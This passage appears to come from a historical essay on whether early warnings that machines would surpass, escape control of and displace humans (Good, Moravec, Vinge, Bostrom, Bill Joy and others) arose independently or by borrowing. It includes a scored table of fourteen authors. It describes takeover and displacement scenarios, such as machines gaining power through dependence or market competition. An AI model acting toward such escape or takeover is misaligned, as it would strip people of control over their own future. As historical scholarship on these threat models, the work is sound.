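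Moravec's debts to earlier writers are harder to trace. In the 1976 essay he names Turing and von Neumann among the early computer scientists who hoped to reproduce thought, and praises Samuel's draughts program. His references include many articles from *Scientific American* but nothing by Good or Vinge. He also shares no phrase with Good, so the grade for the self-improvement claim is "no known contact". Moravec could still have known of Good's idea, since by 1976 Good's paper had been in print for eleven years, Clarke had popularised it, and Moravec was working in a leading AI laboratory.

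The two men disagreed in 1982 about how the change would feel, and the disagreement depended partly on how fast it would happen. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a "soft takeoff" lasting years from a "hard takeoff" that is over very quickly, and classed Moravec's later work as describing a soft takeoff. He told Orban that a transition of about a hundred hours sounded very scary but was not as implausible as most of his friends believed. He mentioned the Slammer worm, which he thought had reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about twenty minutes. Someone with years to improve his own mind might be able to keep up with the progress Moravec described, but nobody could complete the necessary surgery in a few hours.

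### Whether a welcome outcome can be a risk

Moravec predicted that machines would replace people and was mostly pleased about it, so it is unclear whether he discovered a risk. "Risk" implies that something bad may happen, so on a strict reading he discovered an opportunity, although other people dislike the outcome he predicted.

Moravec worked out a way in which machines could displace people without ever disobeying them. He welcomed the prospect, so he does not get credit for warning anyone, but a history of who discovered the risk should still include him. Whether his argument is correct does not depend on how he or anyone else feels about the result.

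Patinkin's test gives a surprising answer for Moravec, who meant the displacement claim more seriously than Turing or Good did. He was writing to defend the replacement of people by their artificial offspring, and he named a book after it. He also knew how the idea would strike his readers, since he told them that it was less bad than it sounded. But he rejected the judgement that they would lose something by it.

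Moravec's rejection depends partly on two factual predictions, that the machines would preserve human culture and that people who wanted to join them could do so. If either is wrong, the outcome may be bad by his own standards too, and the essay gives few reasons for believing the first. He wrote that the machine society could keep what people value "and for its own benefit probably should", but he left the decision to that society and had no plan in case it decided otherwise.

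Because Moravec was an enthusiast, his forecast is useful evidence in one respect. Fear could explain why several worried people imagined the same disaster, but not why Moravec expected the same outcome. He was instead tempted to overestimate how soon the machines would arrive and how capable they would be, and his first date was much too early. Bill Joy later read Moravec's book *Robot* and took its forecast as a reason to stop developing such machines.

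## From the Extropian mailing list to Bill Joy's essay, 1991 to 2000

Vinge and Moravec learned that they agreed only by attending the same conference. From 1991 their readers could argue with one another every day on the Extropian mailing list, and by 1998 Vinge was replying to them there. Anyone who claims that two people on the list reached the same idea independently therefore has to explain why neither saw the other's messages.

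### The Extropian list

The Extropians were technological optimists with libertarian politics who hoped to overcome ageing, death and other limits of human biology. In *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, Tabarrok counts Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, Drexler and Minsky among the prominent members. When he read the mailing list's archive, he was repeatedly surprised by how much of the modern debate about AI and human survival members had already covered in 1996.

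*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the discussions from before 1998 private, but a reader pointed out that the public archive also has messages from 1996 and 1997. The surviving record has a gap before 1996, so it is hard to check who said what first in those years.

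*Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* gave members a common reading list of ten books on the basics of Extropian thought, including Moravec's *Mind Children* and Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. The others deal with subjects such as evolution, the philosophy of mind and free markets. As part of this general education, newcomers who did the reading encountered Moravec's forecast that machines would replace people.

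By 1996 members knew the argument well enough to refer to it in shorthand. A subscriber who signed himself Hal replied to someone's numbered outline of the future in a message headed *Re: Extropian Form Letter*. The outline includes "Intelligence amplification", "Runaway positive feedback of IA" and "Replacement of human society", and explains none of them. Hal doubted parts of the timeline but found the outline a plausible picture of human history.

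Some members wanted the singularity to arrive soon. In March 1999 a group calling themselves Singularitarians started a separate, restricted list. Their announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), states their aim of bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible" and rules out debate about whether it would happen or what it would be. The claims that machines would surpass humans and improve themselves had therefore spread among people who did not all see them as a warning.

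### Vinge meets his critics

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, Moravec, Minsky, Drexler, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among them, so one person could by then email most of the living authors in this history. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to the Extropian list for two weeks in September.

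The replies appear in Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. Hanson opened his reply with Good's 1965 paragraph and described Vinge's paper as an elaboration of it. He disputed the assumption that a more intelligent designer will improve itself faster. He argued that people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as they get better at it. Students learn how to learn, for example, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet chips kept improving at the same steady pace because they had also become harder to design.

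Max More, a leading Extropian, questioned the step that Good had left out. He wrote that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to build anything more intelligent, so a machine at the same level might not manage it either. He added that even a very fast machine would need the help of slower colleagues. Yudkowsky thought More had underestimated how different an AI would be from people, and he began drafting an answer. By 2000 the draft had grown into *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his first long work on how to build a self-improving machine that would be friendly to people. The line of influence runs unbroken from Good through Vinge and More to Yudkowsky.

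Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people called "the singularity": very rapid progress, the arrival of superintelligence, and the impossibility of predicting what follows. He objected to the last one. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because it would be able to arrange the world to suit them.

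Bostrom also called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose some worthier goal. It might just as well want to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a being. This is an early form of his orthogonality thesis. His 2003 version, which became famous, replaced the benches with paperclips and used the example to illustrate a danger.

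Two of the commentators, Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick, quoted another Extropian, Anders Sandberg, who had complained that "we cannot predict anything" ends discussion much as "it is the will of God" does. If they had made the point without quoting him, they would seem to have reached it independently.

Vinge's reply was milder than his 1993 essay. He reduced his position to two statements: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years, and it would lead to progress harder for people to understand than any in the past. Neither mentions control or displacement. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) contains fifteen messages, including two by Vinge and two by Yudkowsky, who had just turned nineteen.

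### Yudkowsky's question about priority

Yudkowsky has said that he learned of these ideas at eleven from Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, one of the ten books on the Extropian reading list. Later he read a page by Vinge about human history reaching "a kind of singularity" and knew at once that he would spend his life on the subject. He published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in early 1996, while still a teenager.

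One of Yudkowsky's arguments was one Solomonoff had also made earlier. If AIs develop faster computers and then run on them, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. Yudkowsky started with a doubling time of two years, so speed would become infinite after four years unless physical limits prevented it.

In a December 1999 post titled *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky asked the Extropian list whether he had been the first to extend the idea of self-improving intelligence to infinity. He credited Vinge and Good with the general idea that intelligence improves intelligence and claimed only the step to infinity, which Solomonoff had published in 1985. Nothing shows that Yudkowsky knew of Solomonoff's paper, and his question suggests that he did not.

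This is one of the better cases of rediscovery in this history, though a narrow one. Both men started from a well-known trend in computer speeds and assumed that computers do the research, and the rest follows by simple arithmetic. Yudkowsky had already learned the surrounding argument from Vinge.

### Bostrom's papers of 1997 and 1998

Bostrom joined the Extropian list in 1995 and earned a doctorate in philosophy in London. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he proposed that philosophers help predict the future of technology, because some of the questions concern the survival of intelligent life and no single science covers them.

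One of Bostrom's examples came from Hanson. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations spreading through space, although the galaxy has billions of habitable planets. Some step between a habitable planet and a spacefaring species must therefore almost always fail, and Hanson called this obstacle the "Great Filter". Humans are already past it if the difficult step is the origin of life, but probably not if it comes after a species invents advanced technology. Bostrom pointed out that finding independently evolved life on Mars would be evidence that the difficult step comes later.

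His other paper argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In the December 1997 version, Bostrom (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is similar, but it refers to "intellectual activities" and does not mention social skills. Social skills matter for the control claim because a machine that can charm its keepers is harder to confine.

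The published version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), compares several estimates of the brain's processing power, including Moravec's, with the trend in hardware. Bostrom's date rests partly on the same evidence as Moravec's and Vinge's. He was open about his sources and did not claim to have discovered the danger. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* likewise describes his later book *Superintelligence* as analytic philosophy applied to a messy set of ideas from the margins of academia.

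### Leslie, Warwick and de Garis

The Canadian philosopher John Leslie approached human extinction through probability theory. His book *The End of the World* (1996) defends the Doomsday argument, which the astronomer Brandon Carter had devised in the 1980s. Bostrom uses a figure of about sixty billion people born so far. Suppose that either 100 billion or 100 trillion people will ever live, and that a person is equally likely to occupy any place in the birth order. Being roughly the sixty-billionth person is then a thousand times more likely if the total is 100 billion. Someone who had put the chance of the smaller total at 1 per cent should raise it to about 91 per cent.

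Many people think the argument is wrong, but they disagree about where. Bostrom had once been sure he could explain the mistake, but by 1998 he was less certain. The argument does not depend on computers, so Leslie could have reached a gloomy view of humanity's prospects without reading Good or Vinge.

For the same reason, the argument does not make Leslie a discoverer of the danger from machines. It gives no information about what will kill people. To name particular threats, Leslie had to survey what others had written about them, and by 1996 both Moravec and Drexler had been in print for years. Bostrom also noticed that if intelligent machines count as humanity's successors for the purpose of the calculation, their replacing people would not be a doomsday. Moravec had taken much the same position for different reasons.

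Kevin Warwick, who built machines as professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, predicted in *March of the Machines* (1997) that robots more intelligent than people would come to dominate them. Wiener had founded cybernetics, and the prospect had been a familiar subject in the field since 1950, so the fair grade for Warwick is probable contact with at least the general idea. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to evolve artificial brains in Japan, had used Good's term in the subtitle of a 1990 paper, which refers to "Moral Dilemmas Concerning the Ultra Intelligent Machine". Good had imagined machines outmanoeuvring people. De Garis added the expectation that, before any such machine existed, people who wanted to build godlike machines would go to war with people who wanted to stop them.

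### How Bill Joy came to worry

Joy had less to do with these circles. He had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. In April 2000 *Wired*, a magazine that until then had promoted digital technology, published his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long warning against robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In it, Joy identifies who had changed his mind.

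Joy dates his unease to an evening in the autumn of 1998, when he was sitting in a hotel bar during a technology conference with John Searle, a philosopher of consciousness. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came over, and he and Searle resumed an argument from an earlier session. Kurzweil said that technology would improve ever faster and that people would turn into robots or merge with them. Searle said they could not, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and thought of it as science fiction, but now someone whose inventions he admired was telling him that it could happen soon.

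Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he predicts that people who merge with their machines will gain near immortality. He spends little time on the danger, though he answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader asks whether people are risking the survival of the human race for this.

The passage that troubled Joy most was a quotation in Kurzweil's book. Its author supposes that machines can do everything better than people. In the first of two cases, people let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that nobody could run it without the machines, and switching them off "would amount to suicide", even though nobody handed over power and the machines didn't seize it. In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs other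 people's labour. It may kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children, or look after them like domestic animals.

Readers learn only on turning the page that this passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but thought that this did not refute his argument. Kaczynski's reasoning was older than Joy's alarm suggests. Butler had described the same gradual dependence in 1863 and compared people's future to that of domestic animals, and Dubarle had feared such an elite in 1948.

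Joy began handing Kurzweil's book to friends to see how they reacted, and at about the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*. This fits the dates in *Timeline of AI safety*, which says *Robot* was published in December 1998 and Kurzweil's book a month later. Joy copied out a passage from *Robot* about marsupials. When a land bridge joined the Americas, more efficient mammals from the north wiped out nearly all the marsupials of the south within a few thousand years. Moravec expects superior robots to do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot companies would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

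Moravec had left out that step in the 1970s, when he said only that machines would outgrow people. In this account, prices could drive people extinct even if the machines were not hostile. He wrote that governments could delay this by taxing the robot companies to support everyone in comfort, "perhaps for a long while", and by passing laws requiring the robots to be nice. Moravec did not expect this to last, and Joy read the book as predicting human extinction.

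Joy then flew to Los Angeles to consult the computer designer Danny Hillis, whose judgement he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This did not comfort Joy, because people also get used to each change in Kaczynski's first scenario.

The last influence on Joy was Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. When he first read it in the 1980s, he found it reassuring, because nanotechnology seemed likely to solve most problems without his help. Physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work. In the summer of 1999, one of them told him that circuits built from single molecules were now practical. He reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers.

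Joy's essay is the best-documented case of transmission on the usual list. He openly credits a book or a person at almost every stage. His account is easier to trust because most of the people he names were alive to contradict him, and it gives him no credit for originality. He names neither Good nor Vinge, whose ideas apparently reached him through other people.

Joy's account of Drexler also shows how such evidence can be lost. Joy had read a detailed warning and forgotten it. If he had written about the danger in 1998 without reopening the book, he could have honestly said that nobody had given him the idea. He had also read Asimov's robot stories as a boy, and he asks himself why he had not worried sooner. Kurzweil mainly gave him a reason to believe that an old idea might come true in his lifetime.

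### Machines that copy themselves

Joy groups robots with engineered germs and microscopic machines because all three might reproduce. A bomb goes off once, he writes, but "one bot can become many". If a device copied itself every hour, and each copy did the same, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day.

Joy also argues that such things would be easier to build than nuclear weapons. Those need rare materials, large plants and secret information, so for decades only governments could make them. He expects the new technologies to need little more than knowledge, which anyone can copy. A small group, or one person as angry as Kaczynski, could then do as much damage as an army, and a well-intentioned laboratory could do the same by accident.

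The replication argument is strongest for germs, which already reproduce using whatever they find in their hosts. Joy also takes seriously what nanotechnologists call "gray goo", tiny machines that spread out of control and consume the living world. The argument is harder to apply to robots, which need chips, motors and metal. People can stop robots from multiplying by closing the factory, unless robots already run it and people depend on what it makes. In that case, the danger rests on Moravec's argument about competition, and the replication argument adds little.

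Replication also does not require intelligence, and gray goo would have about as little as mould. Joy expects intelligent robots mainly because of progress in hardware. He had thought chips would stop improving in about 2010, but molecular electronics persuaded him that they would keep improving for another thirty years. Computers would then be a million times as powerful by 2030, which implies a doubling every eighteen months. He thinks this would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec describe, and that it is "only a small step" from one intelligent robot to a species that makes evolved copies of itself. This is the closest he comes to the self-improvement claim, and he does not explain why the step is small.

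Joy had a different reason for concern from his own experience. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, without much success, and concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things. Engineers who cannot keep an operating system from crashing should not expect to get a successor species right. They might still build a thinking machine, and it could be full of mistakes, so it would be unsafe to rely on a sceptic's argument that software this fragile will never think.

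### The bomb and the case for giving things up

Joy compares his colleagues to the physicists who built the atomic bomb. The physicists began because they feared that Hitler would get one first. They continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, mainly because of momentum, according to Joy. They went ahead with the first test even though an early calculation had suggested that it might set fire to the atmosphere and a later one had put the risk at three in a million. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the plan failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

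Joy finds the new situation worse in some respects than the one the atomic physicists faced. The physicists worked for governments, which could keep secrets and sign treaties, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. The same research had peaceful and destructive uses, and nobody could monitor it by measuring radioactivity. He sees one advantage in the absence of a war, since nobody could justify the work by saying that an enemy was about to get there first.

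Joy considers two other ways to escape the danger and rejects both. Leaving the earth would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. Drexler had suggested a shield of benevolent microscopic machines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy thinks it could attack the living world as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He instead proposes "relinquishment", which means limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Scientists would swear an oath like the one doctors take, report colleagues who broke it, and accept inspections on a scale never tried before, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

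Joy's main precedent is biological weapons. The United States gave them up unilaterally because it realised that they are hard to invent but easy to copy, and an international convention followed in 1972. The example supports him less than he thinks. Governments gave up the weapons but kept studying the diseases, whereas Joy wants people to give up some of the knowledge. In addition, the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. Joy concedes that verification gets harder the more closely forbidden research resembles permitted research, and he does not say where the line between them would run for intelligent machines.

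Joy was the first person on the usual list to argue seriously that people should stop, and Patinkin's test leaves no doubt that he meant it.

### Brown and Duguid's reply

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accuse him of tunnel vision because he looks only at technology and misses the people and institutions that redirect it. In the 1950s, enthusiasts had promised a small nuclear power plant in every home, and pessimists had expected catastrophe, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until about 1999, when consumers began to boycott them.

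They also think Joy skips the difficult stages. They say futurologists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". Joy goes from a small molecule that can copy itself to a species of robots as though there were little in between. Nanotechnology was still almost entirely at the design stage, and robots could not learn in any significant way. Computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old.

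The objection about missing stages is a good one, especially against Joy's "small step". The evidence about robots is out of date, since machines now learn from examples and converse fluently. The nuclear comparison is open to question because public opposition held back power stations, which need customers and planning permission. Joy was writing about weapons, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of those despite the protests. Whether power stations or weapons are the better precedent for superintelligence depends on whether governments come to regard it as a product or as a weapon.

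Brown and Duguid say that Thomas Malthus, who predicted famine, and H. G. Wells, who expected technology to crush society, helped to prevent what they foretold because people heard them and acted. They group Joy with them and thank him for warning of possible trouble. But their confidence that society will respond depends partly on someone warning it, and it gives no assurance that the response will come in time.

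They also say that Joy thought little about how to respond, which is unfair because his essay discusses inspections, treaties and oaths at length. In conversation, people who knew about the dangers had dismissed his arguments for a different reason, telling him that they were "already old hat" and that experts had written about it all before. Joy did not dispute this, but he asked whether any of that writing had reached people.

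## How many of the statements were independent

The table scores fourteen people who argued in their own names, between 1950 and 2000, that machines might surpass people or escape their control. Six are on the usual list, and the other eight are scientists and writers. The year given is for each person's main statement, but the scores also count his other statements up to 2000. "Partly" means he hinted at the claim or made a weaker version of it. The last column gives the strongest evidence of contact with any earlier statement, including fiction.

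| Author | Year | Surpassing | Self-improvement | Control | Displacement | Grade of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | 1950 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Declared borrowing (Butler, old tales) |
| Turing | 1951 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Declared borrowing (Butler) |
| Good | 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declared borrowing (Turing) |
| Clarke | 1962 | Yes | Yes, from 1968 | Yes | Yes | Declared borrowing (Butler, Wiener, Good) |
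| Lem | 1964 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Probable contact (cybernetics) |
| Cade | 1966 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No known contact |
| Lukasiewicz | 1974 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probable contact (Good) |
| Moravec | 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No known contact |
| Minsky | 1984 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Declared borrowing (fiction) |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No known contact |
| Drexler | 1986 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Probable contact (Minsky) |
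| Schwartz | 1987 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No known contact |
| Vinge | 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Declared borrowing (Good, Moravec) |
| Joy | 2000 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Declared borrowing (Moravec, Drexler) |

The table omits novelists, because a novel's plot is not a claim by its author. It also omits Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Leslie, Warwick and de Garis, because they wrote in the 1990s, when the arguments were easy to find, and none qualifies as having no known contact.

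### Three totals

There are fourteen statements if everyone in the table counts. Only four people, Cade, Moravec, Solomonoff and Schwartz, have no declared borrowing or probable contact. None of the four made both the self-improvement claim and the control claim in full. Cade made only the control claim, while Moravec and Solomonoff made only the self-improvement claim. Schwartz hinted at both, so a generous reader could count one person who made both. Counting only the six usual names leaves six statements, one without declared borrowing or probable contact (Moravec's), and none that also makes both claims in full.

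The first total falls so far mainly because seven of the ten excluded authors named an earlier source themselves. The evidence for excluding the other three, Lem, Lukasiewicz and Drexler, is circumstantial, but a reader who rejected all of it would still count at most seven independent authors.

The second total falls to zero because different people made different claims. Nearly everyone made the surpassing claim, so it does little to distinguish them. Only Good, Clarke, Minsky and Vinge made both the self-improvement and the control claims in full. Clarke and Vinge quoted Good, and Minsky probably knew his work. Among people writing in their own names, the combination therefore seems to go back to Good.

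### The rows most open to dispute

The second total excludes Turing and Wiener because both cited Butler, although neither seems to have got the idea of the danger from the other. If only contact with other people in the table ruled someone out, both would be included and the total would be six. The strict grade is fair for the basic idea that machines might rule people, which both men associated with Butler. It is too harsh for their reasoning, since Wiener's argument about machines too fast to correct owes little to Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

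Good's grade matters most to the third total. He acknowledged Turing's work on thinking machines, but there is no record of anyone he knew describing an intelligence explosion before he did. If each claim had its own grade, he would probably count as independent on self-improvement. To count in the third total, he would also need to have thought of the control problem by himself, which is hard to believe because he was Turing's friend.

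Fiction writers may also have combined these ideas before Good. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, describes two possible examples. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (*Weird Tales*, 1929), machines stop needing people to service them, learn to design their own offspring and take over. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), an army builds killer robots that repair and manufacture themselves. The robots become too dangerous for their designers to approach and eventually design new kinds of robot.

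Dick's story appeared five years before Good's lecture at IBM. A remark about science fiction in Good's 1965 paper suggests that he knew some stories of this kind, though nothing shows which ones. Good may have been the first to argue seriously for a connection that had already appeared in magazine fiction.

Lem's grade is debatable. He had no known contact with Good, but he followed the literature on cybernetics, which included Wiener's warnings. Warwick's contact was graded as probable because of his background in cybernetics, so Lem's should be too. Requiring proof that Lem had seen a particular passage by Wiener would raise the second total to five.

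The four rows with no known contact are not very secure either. Moravec and Solomonoff worked in American AI research, and Schwartz was a critic of it. All three wrote at least eleven years after Good's 1965 paper was published. Cade has no such tie, but far less is known about him than about Turing or Vinge. An obscure author is more likely to get this grade because nobody has found his letters or asked him what he read.

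### What a missing name can mean

Proving influence is also difficult. A historian would have to show that the later author knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and could not have thought of it himself. Lukasiewicz's case comes close to meeting all three conditions, because he repeated Good's opening sentence almost word for word. Most of the other cases after 1968 cannot meet the second condition, because Clarke described Good's argument in *Playboy* that year. From then on, a resemblance to Good may show that an author had met the idea, but not where he found it.

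Magazine essays and after-dinner talks seldom cite sources, so an author who names none may still have had one, as Minsky probably did. People also forget what they have read, as Joy did with Drexler.

Conversations are even easier to lose. Vinge had only Ulam's paraphrase when he quoted von Neumann on the singularity. Good and Turing talked for years, but almost no record of their conversations survives.

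Some statements reach a few listeners and are then forgotten for a century. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. Taylor and Dorin describe his imaginary machine as having a brain of wheels joined by bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels turned at the same time, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. Marshall added that the machine might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and that natural selection would then favour those best at finding fuel.

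Marshall wanted to explain how minds work, and his paper contained no warning. But he applied Darwin's theory to machines within about four years of Butler. The paper remained unpublished until 1994, so a historian working before then would probably have thought Butler was alone. There is no sign that either man knew what the other had written.

Besides Butler, another possible common source is the physicist J. D. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). Bernal imagined people replacing parts of their bodies with machinery and living in space colonies that grow, reproduce and compete for sunlight. Clarke called the book "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made". Moravec's machine societies in space also compete to grow fastest. Moravec may never have read Bernal, but two writers who had read him could have agreed about the future without reading each other.

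An idea can also spread without anybody remembering where it came from. Spencer Weinreich, writing on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, says that ideas often seep into "the intellectual water supply" and that people repeat them without much thought. Schwartz may have picked up the idea of an intelligence explosion this way. None of the three grades describes that case, because he would have neither borrowed the idea from Good in the ordinary sense nor discovered it independently.

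The same problem arises in the first known quarrel over priority in this history, which began when Butler thought that George Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated than that, and say people were already discussing the subject by the late nineteenth century.

People may also make similar predictions because they have similar motives. Grba (2025) argues in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical study of AI speculation, that AI researchers have made bold claims since the field began. He blames vague basic assumptions, the researchers' own worldviews and the temptation to profit from the excitement. If he is right, several researchers could predict superhuman machines without hearing the idea from one another or having good evidence. This could explain some of the agreement on the surpassing claim. It explains the control claim less well, because warning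 that machines may be hard to control could put off sponsors.

### How the lists were made

Nobody kept a list of these warnings as people made them. Later writers searched the past for forerunners of their own views and then copied from one another. Vinge's 1993 essay, for example, quotes Ulam on von Neumann and then Good on the ultraintelligent machine. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) gives the same two quotations in the same order, as does Wikipedia's article on the singularity. Agreement between such lists is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

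The article also says that later authors "echoed" von Neumann's view. The word suggests that they had heard it, although Vinge seems to have come up with the term "singularity" independently.

Publication dates can make ideas presented years apart look simultaneous. Von Neumann gave his Illinois lectures in 1949 and died in 1957, and Good first presented his argument in 1958. But the lectures appeared in print only in 1966, the year to which *Scientists in silico?* dates Good's argument.

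Compilers also look for matching words. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* points out that Turing used the word "superseded" in 1951, as Butler had in *Erewhon* and as the physicist Stephen Hawking did in a 2014 warning about AI. The word is too common to be evidence of a link between them. The article also merges two of Turing's talks, so his remark about the next thousand years seems to lead straight into his remark about machines taking control.

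Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, is more careful, but it cannot show how often people had the same idea. It covers only "significant novel ideas and arguments" up to 1993, so someone who independently repeated Good's argument in 1980 would have no entry of their own. Yet when a reader asked what the history was for, Muehlhauser answered that it could help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently.

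Another reader called the selection "cherry picked" because it ignored sceptics. Muehlhauser asked in reply who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Samuel had done so in *Science* in 1960, but the reader instead answered that people rarely bother to criticise an idea before it becomes popular. That is probably true of most people who briefly considered machine takeover and dismissed it.

Bertram Bowden, a British computer pioneer, was one such person. *Scientists in silico?* quotes his joke that there is no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". This is a reasonable point about the first such machine, but it doesn't account for the possibility that later copies would be cheap, on which Solomonoff based his argument. Nobody lists Bowden among the people who considered the danger.

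Leaving out people who considered the question but were not worried hides how common the worry was. Suppose that in 1965 a thousand engineers wondered whether machines might take over, and only the ten who were alarmed published articles. A later compiler would find the same ten articles if those ten engineers had been the only ones to consider the question, although the share who were alarmed would then be 100 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

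People with opposite opinions can use the same list of warnings. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, presents Wiener, like Butler before him, as a prophet whose predictions failed. A commenter on the same page argues that the concern is probably well grounded because so many people have foreseen the problem. Both treat each warning as a separate test of the same idea, but most of the people who gave the warnings had read or heard earlier ones.

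Works in languages other than English are also more likely to be missing from these sources. Čapek's play is the only work in Muehlhauser's bibliography that was not written in English, and Taylor and Dorin say that they searched mainly in English and may have missed relevant texts. Lem wrote in Polish, Alfvén in Swedish and Dubarle in French, and none of them appears in the timeline. These omissions probably make the count of independent statements too low, because an author who read little English was less likely to have come across Good's argument.

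### What historians say about the lineage

Muehlhauser concluded in 2012 that the ideas had developed "gradually as they passed from mind to mind" over many decades, rather than appearing all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men". The table supports him in most cases, since ten of the fourteen authors had declared or probable contact with earlier statements. His timeline is weaker evidence than his wording suggests, because it mostly shows the order of the statements. For example, it lists Williamson's 1947 story before Bostrom's work on badly specified goals, but doesn't show that Bostrom got the idea from Williamson.

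Muehlhauser also wrote that the ideas "grew and mutated". *The Identity of the History of Ideas* (Dunn, 1968) reported that historians in other fields had long objected to such language, complaining that histories of ideas read like sagas in which abstractions perform all the great deeds. In this case, we often know who passed the ideas on. Clarke took Good's argument to the readers of *Playboy*, Vinge took it to a NASA symposium, and Kurzweil gave Joy part of an unpublished book.

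Burden and colleagues write that Vinge "draws heavily" on Good's intelligence explosion. They also describe the modern problem of aligning AI with human values as a refinement of a much older fear that people's creations will turn on them, which they find in *Frankenstein*, Butler and Asimov. This fits the evidence well, since the self-improvement claim can be traced through quotations from Good, while the control claim was so old and widespread that an author could have met it almost anywhere.

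Taylor and Dorin call the present debate the continuation of a conversation that is at least 150 years old. The word "conversation" suits E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence and whose story "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who have become helpless because a machine does everything for them. Marshall fits the description poorly, since hardly anybody outside his club could have heard him.

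Other accounts propose a common source. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies connects Bostrom's superintelligence with the theme of "runaway technology", which became popular after the First World War. According to the essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner gave the theme its standard form in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). This shared theme would help explain why the control claim was so common, but technology can escape human control without any machine redesigning itself.

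*AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* identifies a later source, postwar science fiction. It describes people who expect AI to exterminate humanity as an offshoot of techno-optimism, and it traces that movement's ideas mainly to this fiction, often through films and comics. Minsky and Joy both mentioned such fiction. Turing and Wiener used older books, so postwar stories cannot explain where the warnings of about 1950 came from.

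*Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) argues that before people could imagine human extinction, they had to stop assuming, as people did before the Enlightenment, that the universe was moral and that no species could disappear for good. Geology then revealed past catastrophes, the study of populations treated humanity as a vulnerable species, and probability theory gave people a way to assess distant dangers. Every author who made the displacement claim relied on this change, whether or not he knew the others. This change explains why nobody made the claim in 1600, but not why Moravec and Vinge made it within a few years of each other.

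Moynihan has also been working on a book about nonhuman intelligence and human extinction, *Ants, Aliens, & A.I.*, which his Berggruen Institute profile lists as under contract. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity, wrote a general history called *Human Extinction*. The table of contents listed by the bookseller NHBS groups the history under "existential moods" and leaves the ethics of extinction for a second part. A history of moods is better suited to finding attitudes that many people shared than to establishing who told whom.

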